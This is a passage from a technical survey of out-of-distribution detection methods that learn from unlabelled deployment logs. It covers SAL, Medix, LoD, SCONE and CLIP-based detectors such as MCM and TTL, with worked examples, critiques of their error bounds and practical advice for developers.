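Using random labels does the most damage, and the three-category example shows why. If the familiar dog gets a random wrong label, the difference between the probabilities and the label becomes (0.98, −0.99, 0.01), with a length of 1.39. The unfamiliar animal with the same label gives (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), with a length of 0.88. The ordinary input now has the larger gradient, so the filter picks out the wrong examples. The resulting detector is worse than ASH, which doesn't use deployment data, so using the log with a bad filter can be worse than ignoring it. SAL therefore needs a classifier that is usually right about ordinary inputs. With textures as the outliers, the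 filter missed 17% of them when the ordinary data was CIFAR-10, an easier benchmark with 10 categories, and 30% when it was CIFAR-100.

GradNorm scores an input by the length of its gradient, without projecting the gradient onto a direction. It works well on house numbers but fails on places and textures, so the choice of filter matters mainly for outliers that resemble ordinary images. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the singular vector, though, because GradNorm also uses a different loss, which compares the predictions with a uniform distribution instead of the predicted label. Either difference could explain the failures.

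Without the final classifier, the filtering score alone has an FPR95 of 33.58%, which still beats ASH, but most of the detector's performance comes from the training step. Training works well despite the filter's errors. With textures as the outliers and π at 0.1, the filter missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the ordinary images. Out of 1,000 deployment inputs, it would therefore flag 70 real outliers and 33 ordinary images, so about a third of the candidates would be wrong. At a π of 0.05 nearly half would be wrong, and at 0.5 only about 6%. Yet the trained detector's FPR95 was 5.77%, 5.73% and 5.64% at π values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, presumably because the wrongly flagged images had no pattern in common.

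This tolerance must have a limit. If π were 1% and a filter caught 60% of outliers but wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary inputs, 83% of its candidates would be ordinary.

The main experiment uses a separate reference gradient and singular vector for each predicted category. Sharing one singular vector across categories did slightly better on average, and it is the safer choice when some categories have only a few dozen inputs in the log. When Du and colleagues averaged the scores from several singular vectors, FPR95 on textures rose steadily from 5.73% with one vector to 7.78% with six. Each mixture had only one source of outliers, so that result may not hold for real traffic.

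### Medix: medians and greedy removal

Because the top singular vector maximises a sum of squares, a few extreme inputs can determine its direction. Medix, from Abbas and colleagues, replaces it with the coordinate-wise median, which is the median of each gradient coordinate across all deployment inputs. Extreme values have little effect on a median. For example, the values −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 9 have a mean of 1.82 and a median of 0.1.

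For each deployment input, the filter calculates how much removing that input would shrink the distance between this median and the average gradient on labelled data. It removes the $k$ inputs with the largest effect, recalculates the median and repeats until the largest remaining effect falls below a small value ε. The removed inputs are the candidate outliers, and the method then follows SAL's step 7. The method relies on the distance growing as outliers are added. In a preliminary test, Abbas and colleagues found that it rose steadily as they added more images of house numbers to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

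The median's robustness to extreme values is also a weakness here. Removing any value above the median moves the median by the same amount, whether that value is just above it or enormous. In the example, dropping 9 has the same effect as dropping 0.2. The filter therefore uses only which side of the median an input lies on in each coordinate, not how far away it is. That may be why it had an error rate of 12.5% on an easy synthetic test, where the outliers lay more than 35 standard deviations from the nearest group of ordinary points and a simple cut-off on distance would have made no mistakes.

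Abbas and colleagues claim that Medix "outperforms existing methods across the board". In their main CIFAR-100 table, with π at 0.5, Medix has an average FPR95 of 5.42% and WOODS 6.74%. None of their tables includes SAL, although Medix borrows SAL's last step. Du and colleagues had already published SAL's results at the same π, with an average of 1.4%. The gap is widest on places, where Medix has 15.99% and SAL 1.27%. The omission is conspicuous because the table's FPR95 figures for outlier exposure, the related energy method and WOODS are identical to those in the SAL paper, which lists SAL's results in the next row. Medix also does worse than WOODS in one of its own experiments, by 7.53% to 5.43%, with the 1,000-category ImageNet as ordinary data and textures as outliers.

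The case for Medix is stronger on a larger network. With ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100, its FPR95 on Places was 4.13%, compared with 47.85% for WOODS. When Abbas and colleagues replaced the median filter with a simple one that flags low-confidence inputs, and changed nothing else, FPR95 on Textures rose from 8.02% to 55.54%. This agrees with SAL's ablations, in which training on candidates helped little when the filter was poor.

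Choosing the settings is a bigger obstacle in practice. Abbas and colleagues chose $k$ from 4,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 20,000, and ε from four values, "with the objective of maximizing OOD performance". A deployer can't do that without labelled outliers. If 1% of 100,000 logged inputs are outliers (π = 1%), there are 1,000 outliers, but even the smallest $k$ would remove 4,000 inputs in the first round. SAL, by contrast, sets its threshold using only ordinary data.

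The filter is also slow. In two tests on an A100, a data-centre GPU, it took 75 and 91 minutes to process about 15,000 inputs. If the code recalculates the median from scratch for every removed input, as the published algorithm implies, doubling the inputs quadruples the time, and a million inputs would take more than seven months. The code could instead sort each coordinate once per round and read off all the medians, so the slowness is probably fixable.

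### LoD: learning the filter from deliberately wrong labels

SAL's filter comes from a classifier trained only on ordinary data. *LoD* argues that such a classifier tends to treat outliers as ordinary, and that a good threshold is hard to choose without examples of outliers. It therefore labels every deployment input as one extra category, "unknown", and trains a 101-category classifier on the labelled and deployment data together.

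The "unknown" label is correct for an outlier, but for an ordinary input it is wrong and conflicts with the labelled data. Suppose the network can't tell a dog in the deployment log from a labelled dog, and the loss gives the labelled and deployment data equal weight, as the paper prints it. If 10% of the deployment inputs are outliers (π = 0.1), the network minimises its loss by giving "unknown" a probability of 0.9/1.9, or 47%, for both dogs, so the dog in the log has a loss of about 0.75. A house number looks like nothing in the labelled data, so its loss can fall almost to zero.

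The method averages each deployment input's loss over training, then uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the inputs into two groups by average loss. The low-loss group becomes the candidate outliers, and the last step is the same as SAL's. Averaging over all of training is sensible because networks can eventually memorise wrong labels, which would also lower the losses of ordinary inputs. This didn't happen within the range tested, and results kept improving from 100 to 500 passes through the data.

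The method's FPR95 on the common benchmark is 1.63%, against 1.88% for SAL. With π at 0.5, it is 1.05% against 1.40%. Both gaps are small, but the gap is larger when the outliers are unseen categories from the same image collection, at 13.41% against 19.18% with π at 0.1. Accuracy on ordinary images is about the same as SAL's.

K-means doesn't require the developer to choose a threshold, but it sets one implicitly by always splitting the inputs into two groups that are as compact as possible. If the losses of ordinary inputs follow a bell curve, cutting that curve in half can give more compact groups than separating off a small group of outliers. By my calculation, when 10% of inputs are outliers (π = 0.1), their average loss has to be at least 2.7 standard deviations below the ordinary average for K-means to isolate them. When only 1% are outliers, it has to be about 8 standard deviations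 below. With outliers that rare, K-means could select roughly half of the ordinary inputs as candidates, while SAL's threshold would select about 5% of them.

### Choosing a method

SAL is the best starting point for most developers with a classifier and a π of at least 5%. Its filter needs one gradient per logged input and a single matrix calculation, and its threshold can be set without any known outliers. Sharing one singular vector across all categories is simpler than using one per category and did no worse. LoD is worth trying as a second filter if outliers closely resemble ordinary inputs and the developer can do another full training run.

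WOODS suits cases where accuracy on ordinary inputs matters most, because its constraints protect the classifier during training. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applied it outside the usual benchmark, to plant-disease photographs mixed with ImageNet-O, a set of images from categories outside the standard ImageNet list. The study treats a detector trained on labelled outliers as an approximate upper bound on performance, so a developer who already has such labels should use them. I see little reason to choose Medix until someone compares it directly with SAL using settings chosen without outliers.

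With any filter, it is worth reading 100 candidate outliers before training on them, to check that any ordinary inputs among them don't share a pattern, such as all being screenshots or in one language.

The published results offer no guidance for a π of around 1%, but a developer could first raise π by filtering the inputs with an existing detector. Suppose that detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs and catches 57% of outliers, as ASH did on the benchmark. About 10% of the flagged inputs will then be outliers, which is the π of the common experiment. The developer then runs SAL on the flagged inputs only, using as the reference set only those ordinary examples that the old detector also flags. Including the other ordinary examples would teach the new detector to reject unusual but legitimate inputs. The new detector must be used only as a second check on inputs the old one flags, so it can't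 recover the 43% of outliers that the old one accepts.

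## When the separating step is guaranteed to work

All the benchmark logs contained at least 5% outliers, and each log's outliers came from a single source. A developer with a different kind of log needs to know what makes the separating step work. Du and colleagues proved error bounds for SAL's filter, and Abbas and colleagues proved them for the Medix filter. The bounds show which quantities matter, but none gives a usable error rate for a real network.

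### Why a mixture needs assumptions

Suppose 45% of an assistant's traffic is about cats, 45% about dogs and 10% about tax. These figures alone don't show which part is ordinary. If a reference set of ordinary traffic is half cats and half dogs, the tax questions must be outliers, so the outlier fraction π is at least 10%. But π could also be 20%, with half of the outliers about tax, a quarter about cats and a quarter about dogs, because that mixture produces exactly the same traffic. The cat outliers might be questions about a disease the model never learned about.

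A reference set gives more than a lower bound on π, though. Write $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{log}}(x)$ for how common an input $x$ is among ordinary inputs, among outliers and in the whole log. Dividing the mixture equation by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{log}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

The log and the reference set are enough to estimate the left side. The right side rises with $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ whatever π is, so a developer with perfect estimates could rank all inputs by how likely they are to be outliers without knowing π, but choosing a cutoff requires π. At a π of 0.1, an input is probably an outlier only if it is more than nine times as common among outliers as among ordinary inputs. At a π of 0.01, it has to be more than 99 times as common.

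No feasible sample is large enough to estimate these ratios well for images or long texts, because almost every input is unique. Filters therefore use a substitute, such as the squared projection of a gradient onto one direction, and they work only if the substitute ranks inputs in roughly the same order as the ratios do. Some hallucination detectors use no reference set, which requires further assumptions that a later section covers.

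### Learning from ordinary examples alone

Much of the theory concerns a harder problem, in which the learner sees only ordinary examples and no deployment data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang et al., 2024) studies this problem using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to get close to the best possible error with high probability. The paper proves that learning is impossible in several settings and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some practical ones.

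Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that having no inputs in common between the two distributions does not guarantee that a learner can separate them, even if it can draw any finite number of examples. Infinitely many ordinary distributions are compatible with any finite sample, so a new input that differs slightly from every example could come from either distribution. The learner can safely accept only exact copies of its examples.

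A gap between the two distributions solves this. If every outlier lies more than a distance τ from every ordinary input, the learner can accept everything within τ of an example, much as nearest-neighbour detectors such as KNN+ do. The table shows Garov and Chaudhuri's results for this and other assumptions.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Does one sample size work for every case? |
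|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a limited size |
| A smooth density for either distribution | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a limited size |
| A convex ordinary region (no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| A convex region and a density for ordinary inputs | Yes | No, even if the region has a limited size |

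A sample size that works in every case can still be enormous. A region ten τ wide contains about ten cells of width τ in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions. Embeddings have at least hundreds of dimensions, so the gap helps only if ordinary embeddings occupy a small part of that space.

Deployment data makes the problem easier because the log contains a sample of the outliers that actually arrive, so the learner no longer has to prepare for every outlier that an assumption allows.

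### SAL's two filtering errors

SAL's filter can flag an ordinary input by mistake or miss an outlier. Du and colleagues write ERR_in for the share of ordinary deployment inputs it flags and ERR_out for the share of outliers it misses. They prove that, with enough data and with probability at least 90%,

$$\text{ERR}_{\text{in}} \le \frac{1}{T}\Big[8\beta_1R^* + O\big(\sqrt{d/n}\big) + O\big(\sqrt{d/((1-\pi)m)}\big)\Big],$$

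$$\text{ERR}_{\text{out}} \le \delta(T) + \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[O\big(\sqrt{d/n}\big) + O\big(\sqrt{\max\{d,\Delta^2/\pi^2\}/((1-\pi)m)}\big)\Big],$$

$$\text{where}\quad \delta(T)=\frac{\max\{0,\,1-\Delta/\pi\}}{1-T/M'},\qquad \Delta = 0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2 - 8\beta_1R^*.$$

Here $T$ is the filtering threshold, $M'$ is the largest possible filtering score, $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of labelled and deployment examples, and $d$ is the number of weights in the classifier. The ID risk $R^*$ is the lowest average loss that any setting of the weights can reach on ordinary data. β₁ limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights change, ζ measures how much the log differs from ordinary data, and η is a free parameter between 0 and 1 in the proof. The O terms omit constants.

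The bound on ERR_in uses the fact that, for a smooth loss, an input with a small loss also has a small gradient. If the classifier can fit ordinary data well, ordinary inputs have low scores on average, and few can score far above that average. For example, if their average score is 0.5, at most 10% can score above 5.

The proof for ERR_out starts from the difference ζ between the log's average gradient and that of ordinary data. The top singular vector has the largest total squared projection, so the average score over the whole log is at least about ζ². Ordinary inputs contribute almost nothing to this average, so the outliers, which make up a share π of the log, must have an average score of at least about ζ²/π. If their average is high enough, few of them can be below the threshold.

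The sampling terms are far too large to give an actual error rate. With about 2.2 million weights and 25,000 labelled examples, the benchmark's Wide ResNet-40-2 has a $\sqrt{d/n}$ of about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The terms still show how the need for data grows as π falls. Those for missed outliers contain 1/π, so if π drops from 10% to 1%, keeping them the same size takes roughly 100 times as many examples, both labelled and unlabelled.

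### How different the outliers have to be

The main error term, δ(T), remains even with unlimited data. Du and colleagues prove that it vanishes if

$$\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta_1R^*} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}.$$

If the ID risk is negligible, this requires a ζ of at least 0.32 when π is 0.1 and 0.71 when π is 0.5. Rarer outliers are harder to separate despite this lower threshold, because of how Du's thesis defines ζ. It is a lower limit on the distance between the average gradient of ordinary data and that of the whole log, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. Outliers make up a fraction π of the log, so this distance is π times the gap $g$ between the average gradients of ordinary data and outliers. Setting ζ = πg turns the condition into $g \ge 1.011/\sqrt{\pi}$.

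| π | Required ζ | Required gap $g$ for the outliers | ζ measured by Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.1 | not measured |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.0 | 4.18 |

The same correction applies to the outliers' scores, whose guaranteed average falls as outliers get rarer. Du and colleagues describe this average as at least $C/\pi$ for a positive constant $C$, which suggests the opposite, but $C$ contains ζ², so the lower bound is proportional to π.

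Du and colleagues measured ζ with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and textures as the outliers, and concluded that the condition holds easily in practice. At a π of 1 the log contains only outliers, so the measured value of 4.18 is the gap $g$. By the definition, ζ should then be about 0.42 at a π of 0.1, but the measured value is 1.09. All seven published values lie within about 0.03 of the line 0.74 + 3.44π, so a log with no outliers would have a ζ of about 0.74 and pass the check. This is probably because the ordinary images in the log were not in the classifier's training set, and unseen images tend to have larger gradients. If ζ is instead calculated from the definition with $g$ at 4.18, the condition fails when π is below about 6%. A developer running this check should first measure ζ between the training data and a held-out ordinary batch, and use that value as the zero point.

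Ignoring the ID risk $R^*$ is also questionable. Du and colleagues argue that $R^*$ can be close to zero for very large networks, but the classifier in this experiment mislabels about a quarter of new ordinary images, so there is little reason to be confident that $R^*$ is close to zero here. If β₁ were 1, an $R^*$ of 0.01 would raise the required ζ at a π of 0.1 from 0.32 to 0.89, and an $R^*$ of 0.05 would raise it to 1.59, above the measured value.

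A more basic problem is that the condition depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies ζ and $\sqrt{8\beta_1R^*}$ by ten but leaves $\sqrt{\pi}$ unchanged. The filter's threshold comes from the labelled data, so it still picks the same inputs, but the condition becomes easier to meet.

The cause seems to be a missing factor of $1/M'$ in the proof. Du's thesis divides the outliers' scores by $M'$ so that they lie between 0 and 1, but then uses the average of the undivided scores. With the factor restored, the numerator of δ(T) becomes $1-\Delta/(\pi M')$, which reaches zero only if every outlier gets the largest possible score. $M'$ is also much larger than 1, because a gap of 4.18 implies an average score of at least 17.5 for the textures.

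The corrected bound can still be informative. If the outliers' guaranteed average were 60% of the maximum and the threshold were 10% of the maximum, the bound's main term would be 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

### The bounds for Medix

Abbas and colleagues analyse an ideal filter that knows how many ordinary inputs the log contains and keeps exactly that many. It chooses the set whose coordinate-wise median gradient is closest to the reference gradient. Finding this set is computationally intractable, so Medix removes inputs greedily instead, and the theorems don't cover the greedy version. For a π of at most 1/2, the bounds for the ideal filter are

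$$\text{ERR}_{\text{in}} \le \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \text{sampling term},\qquad \text{ERR}_{\text{out}} \le \frac{1-\pi}{2\pi} + \text{separation term} + \text{sampling term}.$$

The separation term shrinks exponentially as the outliers' gradients move away from the reference gradient. The sampling terms shrink as the log grows, but slowly when outliers are rare. At a π of 0.1, keeping the sampling term for missed outliers below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 30 million inputs.

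The remaining terms depend only on π. The table compares them with the errors of a filter that flags the right number of inputs at random.

| π | Ordinary inputs flagged: bound | At random | Outliers missed: bound | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 5% | 950% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 10% | 450% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both bounds are below 100% only when π is between 1/3 and 1/2. The main experiments use π = 1/2, where the bound on flagged ordinary inputs is 100%. Neither bound is better than random flagging at any π up to 1/2.

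The bound on flagged ordinary inputs is weak because it follows from counting alone. The ideal filter keeps as many inputs as there are ordinary ones, so for each outlier it keeps, it flags one ordinary input. Any filter that keeps this many inputs therefore can't flag more ordinary inputs than there are outliers. The case for Medix has to rest on its experiments instead.

### Measured errors and learning from wrong labels

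SAL's filter made more errors in the conditions that its theory predicts are harder. With textures as the outliers, it missed more outliers on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged more ordinary images (3.7% against 1.8% at a π of 0.1). Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the predicted labels, which are wrong more often on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the filter missed 37% of outliers at a π of 0.05, 20% at 0.5 and 29% at 1, and they note that their bound falls and rises in the same way.

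In these settings, Du and colleagues found that the condition for a vanishing main error held, yet the filter missed at least a fifth of the outliers at every π. The huge sampling terms could formally account for errors this large, but so could the missing factor.

By contrast, SAL wrongly flagged at most 4.8% of ordinary images in these tests. The threshold explains this without any gradient theory, because SAL sets it so that 5% of the labelled data lies above it. This low rate depends on ordinary deployment inputs resembling the labelled data.

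Du and colleagues also bound the error of the final classifier $\hat g$, which learns from the imperfect candidates:

$$R(\hat g) \le \min_g R(g) + \frac{3.5L\,\delta(T)}{1-\delta(T)} + \frac{9(1-\pi)L\beta_1R^*}{\pi(1-\delta(T))T} + \text{sampling terms}.$$

The risk $R(g)$ is a detector's average loss on ordinary inputs plus its average loss on outliers, and $L$ is the largest possible loss on one input. The δ(T) term accounts for missed outliers. Since the risk can't exceed 2L, the bound is uninformative once δ(T) exceeds about 36%. The next term accounts for ordinary inputs among the candidates, and it is 11 times as large when π is 1% as when π is 10%.

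In practice the classifier tolerates wrong candidates much better than this. Suppose a share ρ of the candidates are ordinary inputs flagged by chance, and the caught outliers are typical of all outliers. Then

$$\frac{p_{\text{candidates}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\rho)\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} + \rho,$$

which again rises with $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$. An ideal classifier trained on these candidates would rank inputs in the same order as one trained on perfectly labelled outliers. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the ranking, so with unlimited data the wrong labels would cost nothing.

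The filter still matters when data is limited. If the training loss gives both groups equal weight and a third of the candidates are wrong, the ideal classifier gives a typical ordinary input a 25% chance of being a candidate and a clear outlier nearly 100%. Without filtering, at a π of 0.1, the ordinary input would get 47%. The clear outlier would still score higher, but training noise can more easily blur the smaller difference.

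The FPR95 on textures supports this account. It was 5.77% at a π of 0.05, where nearly half of the candidates were ordinary images, and 5.92% at a π of 1, where none were. Wrong candidates therefore can't explain most of the remaining error. Missed outliers do little harm either, because SAL leaves everything below the threshold out of training, so they are never trained on with the wrong label.

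The weak point of the argument is that the filter's mistakes on ordinary inputs are systematic. It flags those with large gradients, which are mostly the ones the classifier is unsure about, so the detector may learn to reject that kind of input. FPR95 can hide this, because it lets a detector reject 5% of ordinary inputs without penalty. A detector that rejected exactly the 3.7% of CIFAR-100 images that the filter wrongly flagged would score no worse on the benchmark, but people who regularly send such images would have nearly all of them rejected. A developer can check for this by running the trained detector on the held-out reference set and comparing the categories, languages or sources of the rejected and accepted examples.

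## Large pretrained models and inputs that shift in more than one way

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a harder task than the one WOODS and SAL address. Its example is a camera system that learned from sunny roads and later encounters cars in snow and a deer. The system should still recognise the cars, but it shouldn't give the deer one of its known labels. The snow is a covariate shift and the deer is a semantic shift. Both look unlike the training data, so a filter that only measures how unusual an input is will tend to treat them the same way.

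### SCONE: a margin for familiar things in a new form

SCONE, the method in that paper, adds the term that the two-part mixture lacked:

$$P_{\text{deployment}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{ordinary}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 images with random noise added as the covariate-shifted data. The semantic outliers come from a standard dataset, such as images of house numbers. The log is 40% ordinary images, 50% noisy images and 10% semantic outliers.

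WOODS does badly on such a log because its objective penalizes every accepted deployment input. Rejecting all the noisy images reduces that penalty five times as much as rejecting all the house numbers. The network therefore learns to give every category a low score on noisy images, and its accuracy on them drops to 52.76%, compared with 75.05% for the same network trained normally, without deployment data.

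SCONE keeps the WOODS objective but demands more of the labelled images. Using the energy score $E_\theta$, which is strongly negative when the network supports some category, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{E_\theta(\tilde x_i)\le 0\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{E_\theta(x_j)\ge\eta\}\le\alpha,$$

with the same limit τ on classification errors as before. The margin η is a negative number, and WOODS is the special case η = 0. With ten categories, an energy of −10 requires the highest category score to be at least 7.7, so the network has to support its answer strongly on at least 95% of the labelled images (α is 0.05).

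Noise is less likely to change a model's answer when the correct class has a higher clean score. Suppose noise lowers the "dog" score of a dog image by 4 and raises its "cat" score to 2. If the clean "dog" score was 8, it falls to 4 and the answer is still "dog". If it was 5, it falls to 1 and the answer changes to "cat".

Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two categories. Suppose every shifted input lies within a distance δ of some labelled input of the same category, and the difference between the two category scores changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the network classifies all labelled inputs correctly with energy below η, and

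$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta,$$

then it also classifies every shifted input correctly and accepts it. With $L\delta = 4$, η has to be below about −2.7. The acceptance half of the result is empty, though. The proof sets the two scores to $+s$ and $-s$, and the energy of such a pair is never above −log 2, so this detector accepts every possible input, deer included. The theorem supports the claim about accuracy and has no bearing on whether the detector can still reject new categories.

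The experiment does bear on that, and it shows a real cost:

| Margin η | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 94.86% | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| −2 | 95.00% | 58.47% | 3.19% |
| −10 | 94.65% | 84.69% | 10.86% |
| −20 | 94.81% | 84.57% | 19.04% |

Out of 10,000 inputs from this log, the margin of −10 gives about 1,600 more correct answers on noisy images than WOODS and accepts about 90 more house numbers. Most developers would accept that trade-off, but it is less favourable when shifted inputs are rarer. When only 10% of the log is noisy, SCONE has an accuracy of 78.27% on noisy images and an FPR95 of 10.61%, compared with 73.65% and 1.47% for WOODS. Out of 10,000 inputs, SCONE then gives about 46 more correct answers on noisy images and accepts about 91 more outliers.

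The pattern holds on larger images. In a test with a ResNet-34, 100 ImageNet categories, and wildlife photographs as the new categories, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.46% to 65.34%, but FPR95 also rose, from 10.50% to 27.13%.

None of these figures measures how often the detector rejects a noisy picture of a known object, although accepting such pictures is half of the task. Accuracy counts whether the classifier names the right category, even if the detector would have rejected the image, and FPR95 uses a threshold set on clean images. Bai and colleagues plot the energies of clean and noisy images and find that they overlap more under SCONE than under WOODS. That is encouraging, but a developer should measure the rejection rate directly on a few hundred shifted examples.

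### What a thousand labels buy

Those examples need labels, and labels help a lot here. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three-part log but has a person label a small number of selected inputs. The method scores every deployment input with SAL's filter and sends the highest-scoring ones to the annotator, who picks a known category or answers "none of these". Inputs with a known category join the classifier's training data, and the "none of these" inputs are used as outliers to train the detector.

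None of the first 100 inputs chosen this way were ordinary, so the score does find unusual inputs. But only 43 were new categories, and the other 57 were noisy images of known objects. Labels matter because without them, SAL would have treated all 100 as outliers. Unlike the wrong candidates in SAL's own experiments, the 57 noisy images share an obvious feature, so a detector trained on them as outliers would probably learn to reject noisy images in general.

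The table gives results with textures as the new categories. SCONE uses no labels from the log.

| Labels | How the inputs were chosen | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SCONE) | – | 85.56% | 37.15% |
| 100 | highest scores | 86.62% | 22.16% |
| 100 | closest to the 95% threshold | 85.12% | 41.72% |
| 500 | highest scores | 89.96% | 7.50% |
| 1,000 | highest scores | 90.31% | 4.91% |
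| 1,000 | at random | 89.22% | 9.45% |
| 2,000 | highest scores | 91.09% | 3.60% |

Choosing borderline inputs, a common strategy for labelling classifier data, worked worst because only 6 of those 100 inputs came from new categories. Labelling a random sample did surprisingly well, achieving about 86% of the improvement in FPR95 over SCONE, so most of the benefit comes from having labels at all. A developer who has labelled 1,000 random inputs to estimate π already has the labels needed for the random-sample method.

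Random sampling looks this good partly because new categories make up a tenth of the log, so the sample includes about 100 labelled outliers. If new categories made up 1% of the log, the same sample would contain about 10 outliers, and choosing by score would matter much more. The labels in these experiments seem to be the datasets' own, so the results don't account for annotators' mistakes.

### Detecting unfamiliar images from class names

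Everything so far assumes a classifier trained on labelled images. CLIP, a 2021 model trained to match images with their captions, can classify images without that training. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and an image's embedding lies close to the embedding of a fitting description. To build a classifier, a developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a truck", and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

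Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a detector known as MCM. Its score is

$$S(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,t_c)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,\,t_j)/T}},$$

where $z$ is the image's embedding, $t_c$ is the embedding of the description of category $c$, and $T$ is a temperature that controls how much small differences count. Suppose there are three categories and $T$ is 0.05. An image with similarities 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 scores about 0.75, and one with similarities 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19 scores about 0.40. The second image fits nothing on the list well, so the detector rejects it. Changing the categories only takes editing the list.

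On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, MCM's FPR95 averages 42.77% over four sets of outliers (wildlife, two collections of scenes, and textures). MCM's weakness is that it compares an image only with the categories it should accept. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a very large number of "negative" words from a text corpus. An image that fits one of those words better than any category is probably an outlier. This lowers the average to 26.10%, but someone has to choose the words before deployment.

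### Learning from the test stream

Newer methods get this information from the unlabelled images that arrive while the detector is running. OODD (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores the embeddings least similar to the training data and lowers the score of any new image that resembles them. AdaNeg (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) also stores image embeddings from the stream, choosing them with a fixed list of outside words.

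Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, learn new descriptions instead of storing images. The method works on batches of 64 images:

1. MCM scores each image, and a threshold splits the scores into two groups that are as compact as possible. The lower group gets the provisional label "outlier".
2. Each category has a second description, which also starts as "a photo of a dog". The category name stays fixed, but training can change the vectors that stand for "a photo of a". Everything else in CLIP is frozen.
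3. For each image, the method computes the share $p$ of its total similarity that goes to the second set of descriptions. This is 50% for every image at first, because the two sets are identical. Training raises $p$ for the provisional outliers and lowers it for the rest.
4. Some provisional outliers are really ordinary images with low scores. The method splits the provisional outliers again, this time by $p$, and pushes $p$ down for the lower group.
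5. A bank stores up to 2,048 of the learned descriptions, keeping those least similar to any real category.
6. The final score is the MCM score minus a small multiple of the image's similarity to the closest description in the bank.

Steps 4 and 5 account for much of the improvement. Step 3 alone lowers the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 42.77% to 30.56%. Adding step 4 lowers it to 24.59%, and adding the bank as well lowers it to 12.46%.

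The table compares these methods using the figures that Ye and colleagues report, all with the same version of CLIP.

| Method | What it learns about outliers from | FPR95, wildlife | FPR95, textures | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | nothing | 30.92% | 57.85% | 42.77% |
| Negative labels | a fixed list of words | 2.00% | 45.00% | 26.10% |
| OODD | the stream | 2.13% | 28.53% | 23.64% |
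| AdaNeg | the stream and a fixed list | 0.90% | 29.27% | 19.22% |
| TTL | the stream | 0.42% | 26.39% | 12.46% |

Methods that learn from the stream don't always do best. CSP, another 2024 method with a fixed word list, averages 17.51%, which is better than AdaNeg. But Ye and colleagues point out that CSP and AdaNeg use words suited to the ImageNet test, and on CIFAR-100 CSP averages 71.01%, hardly better than MCM's 73.09%. OODD does slightly worse than MCM there, at 74.24%, probably because a list of suspicious images doesn't help much when the score used to pick them is poor. TTL gets 2.36%, close to SAL's 1.88% on a similar set of outliers, even though TTL needed only the category names and SAL needed 25,000 labelled images.

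The comparison favours TTL because TTL learns from the same images it is scored on, and each stream contains outliers from a single collection. These are seen-outlier tests, like those of WOODS and SAL. When outliers are rare, step 1 can also label about half of the ordinary images "outlier", as the K-means split in LoD can. Step 4 corrects only some of these errors.

TTL is modestly slower than MCM, taking 11.40 milliseconds per image against 8.18. If it stops learning after 1,280 images, the time falls to 8.36 milliseconds and FPR95 rises only to 14.21%. A stream with 10% outliers would have included about 128 of them by then. Stopping early makes sense only if later outliers resemble the early ones, but a developer who expected that would have less need to adapt. *TINS* (2026) gets lower error rates by using more computation. Going from 0 to 40 optimisation steps cut its FPR95 from 21.80%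 to 6.66% and its speed from 263 to 105 images a second.

*PROTON* (2026), a method for medical images, avoids storing outliers. It stores only images that CLIP-style matching assigns to a category with high confidence, and uses plain MCM until every category has five of them. This keeps most unfamiliar images out of memory, but rare categories delay adaptation. If one diagnosis appears once in 1,000 scans, the detector will need about 5,000 scans before it starts to adapt.

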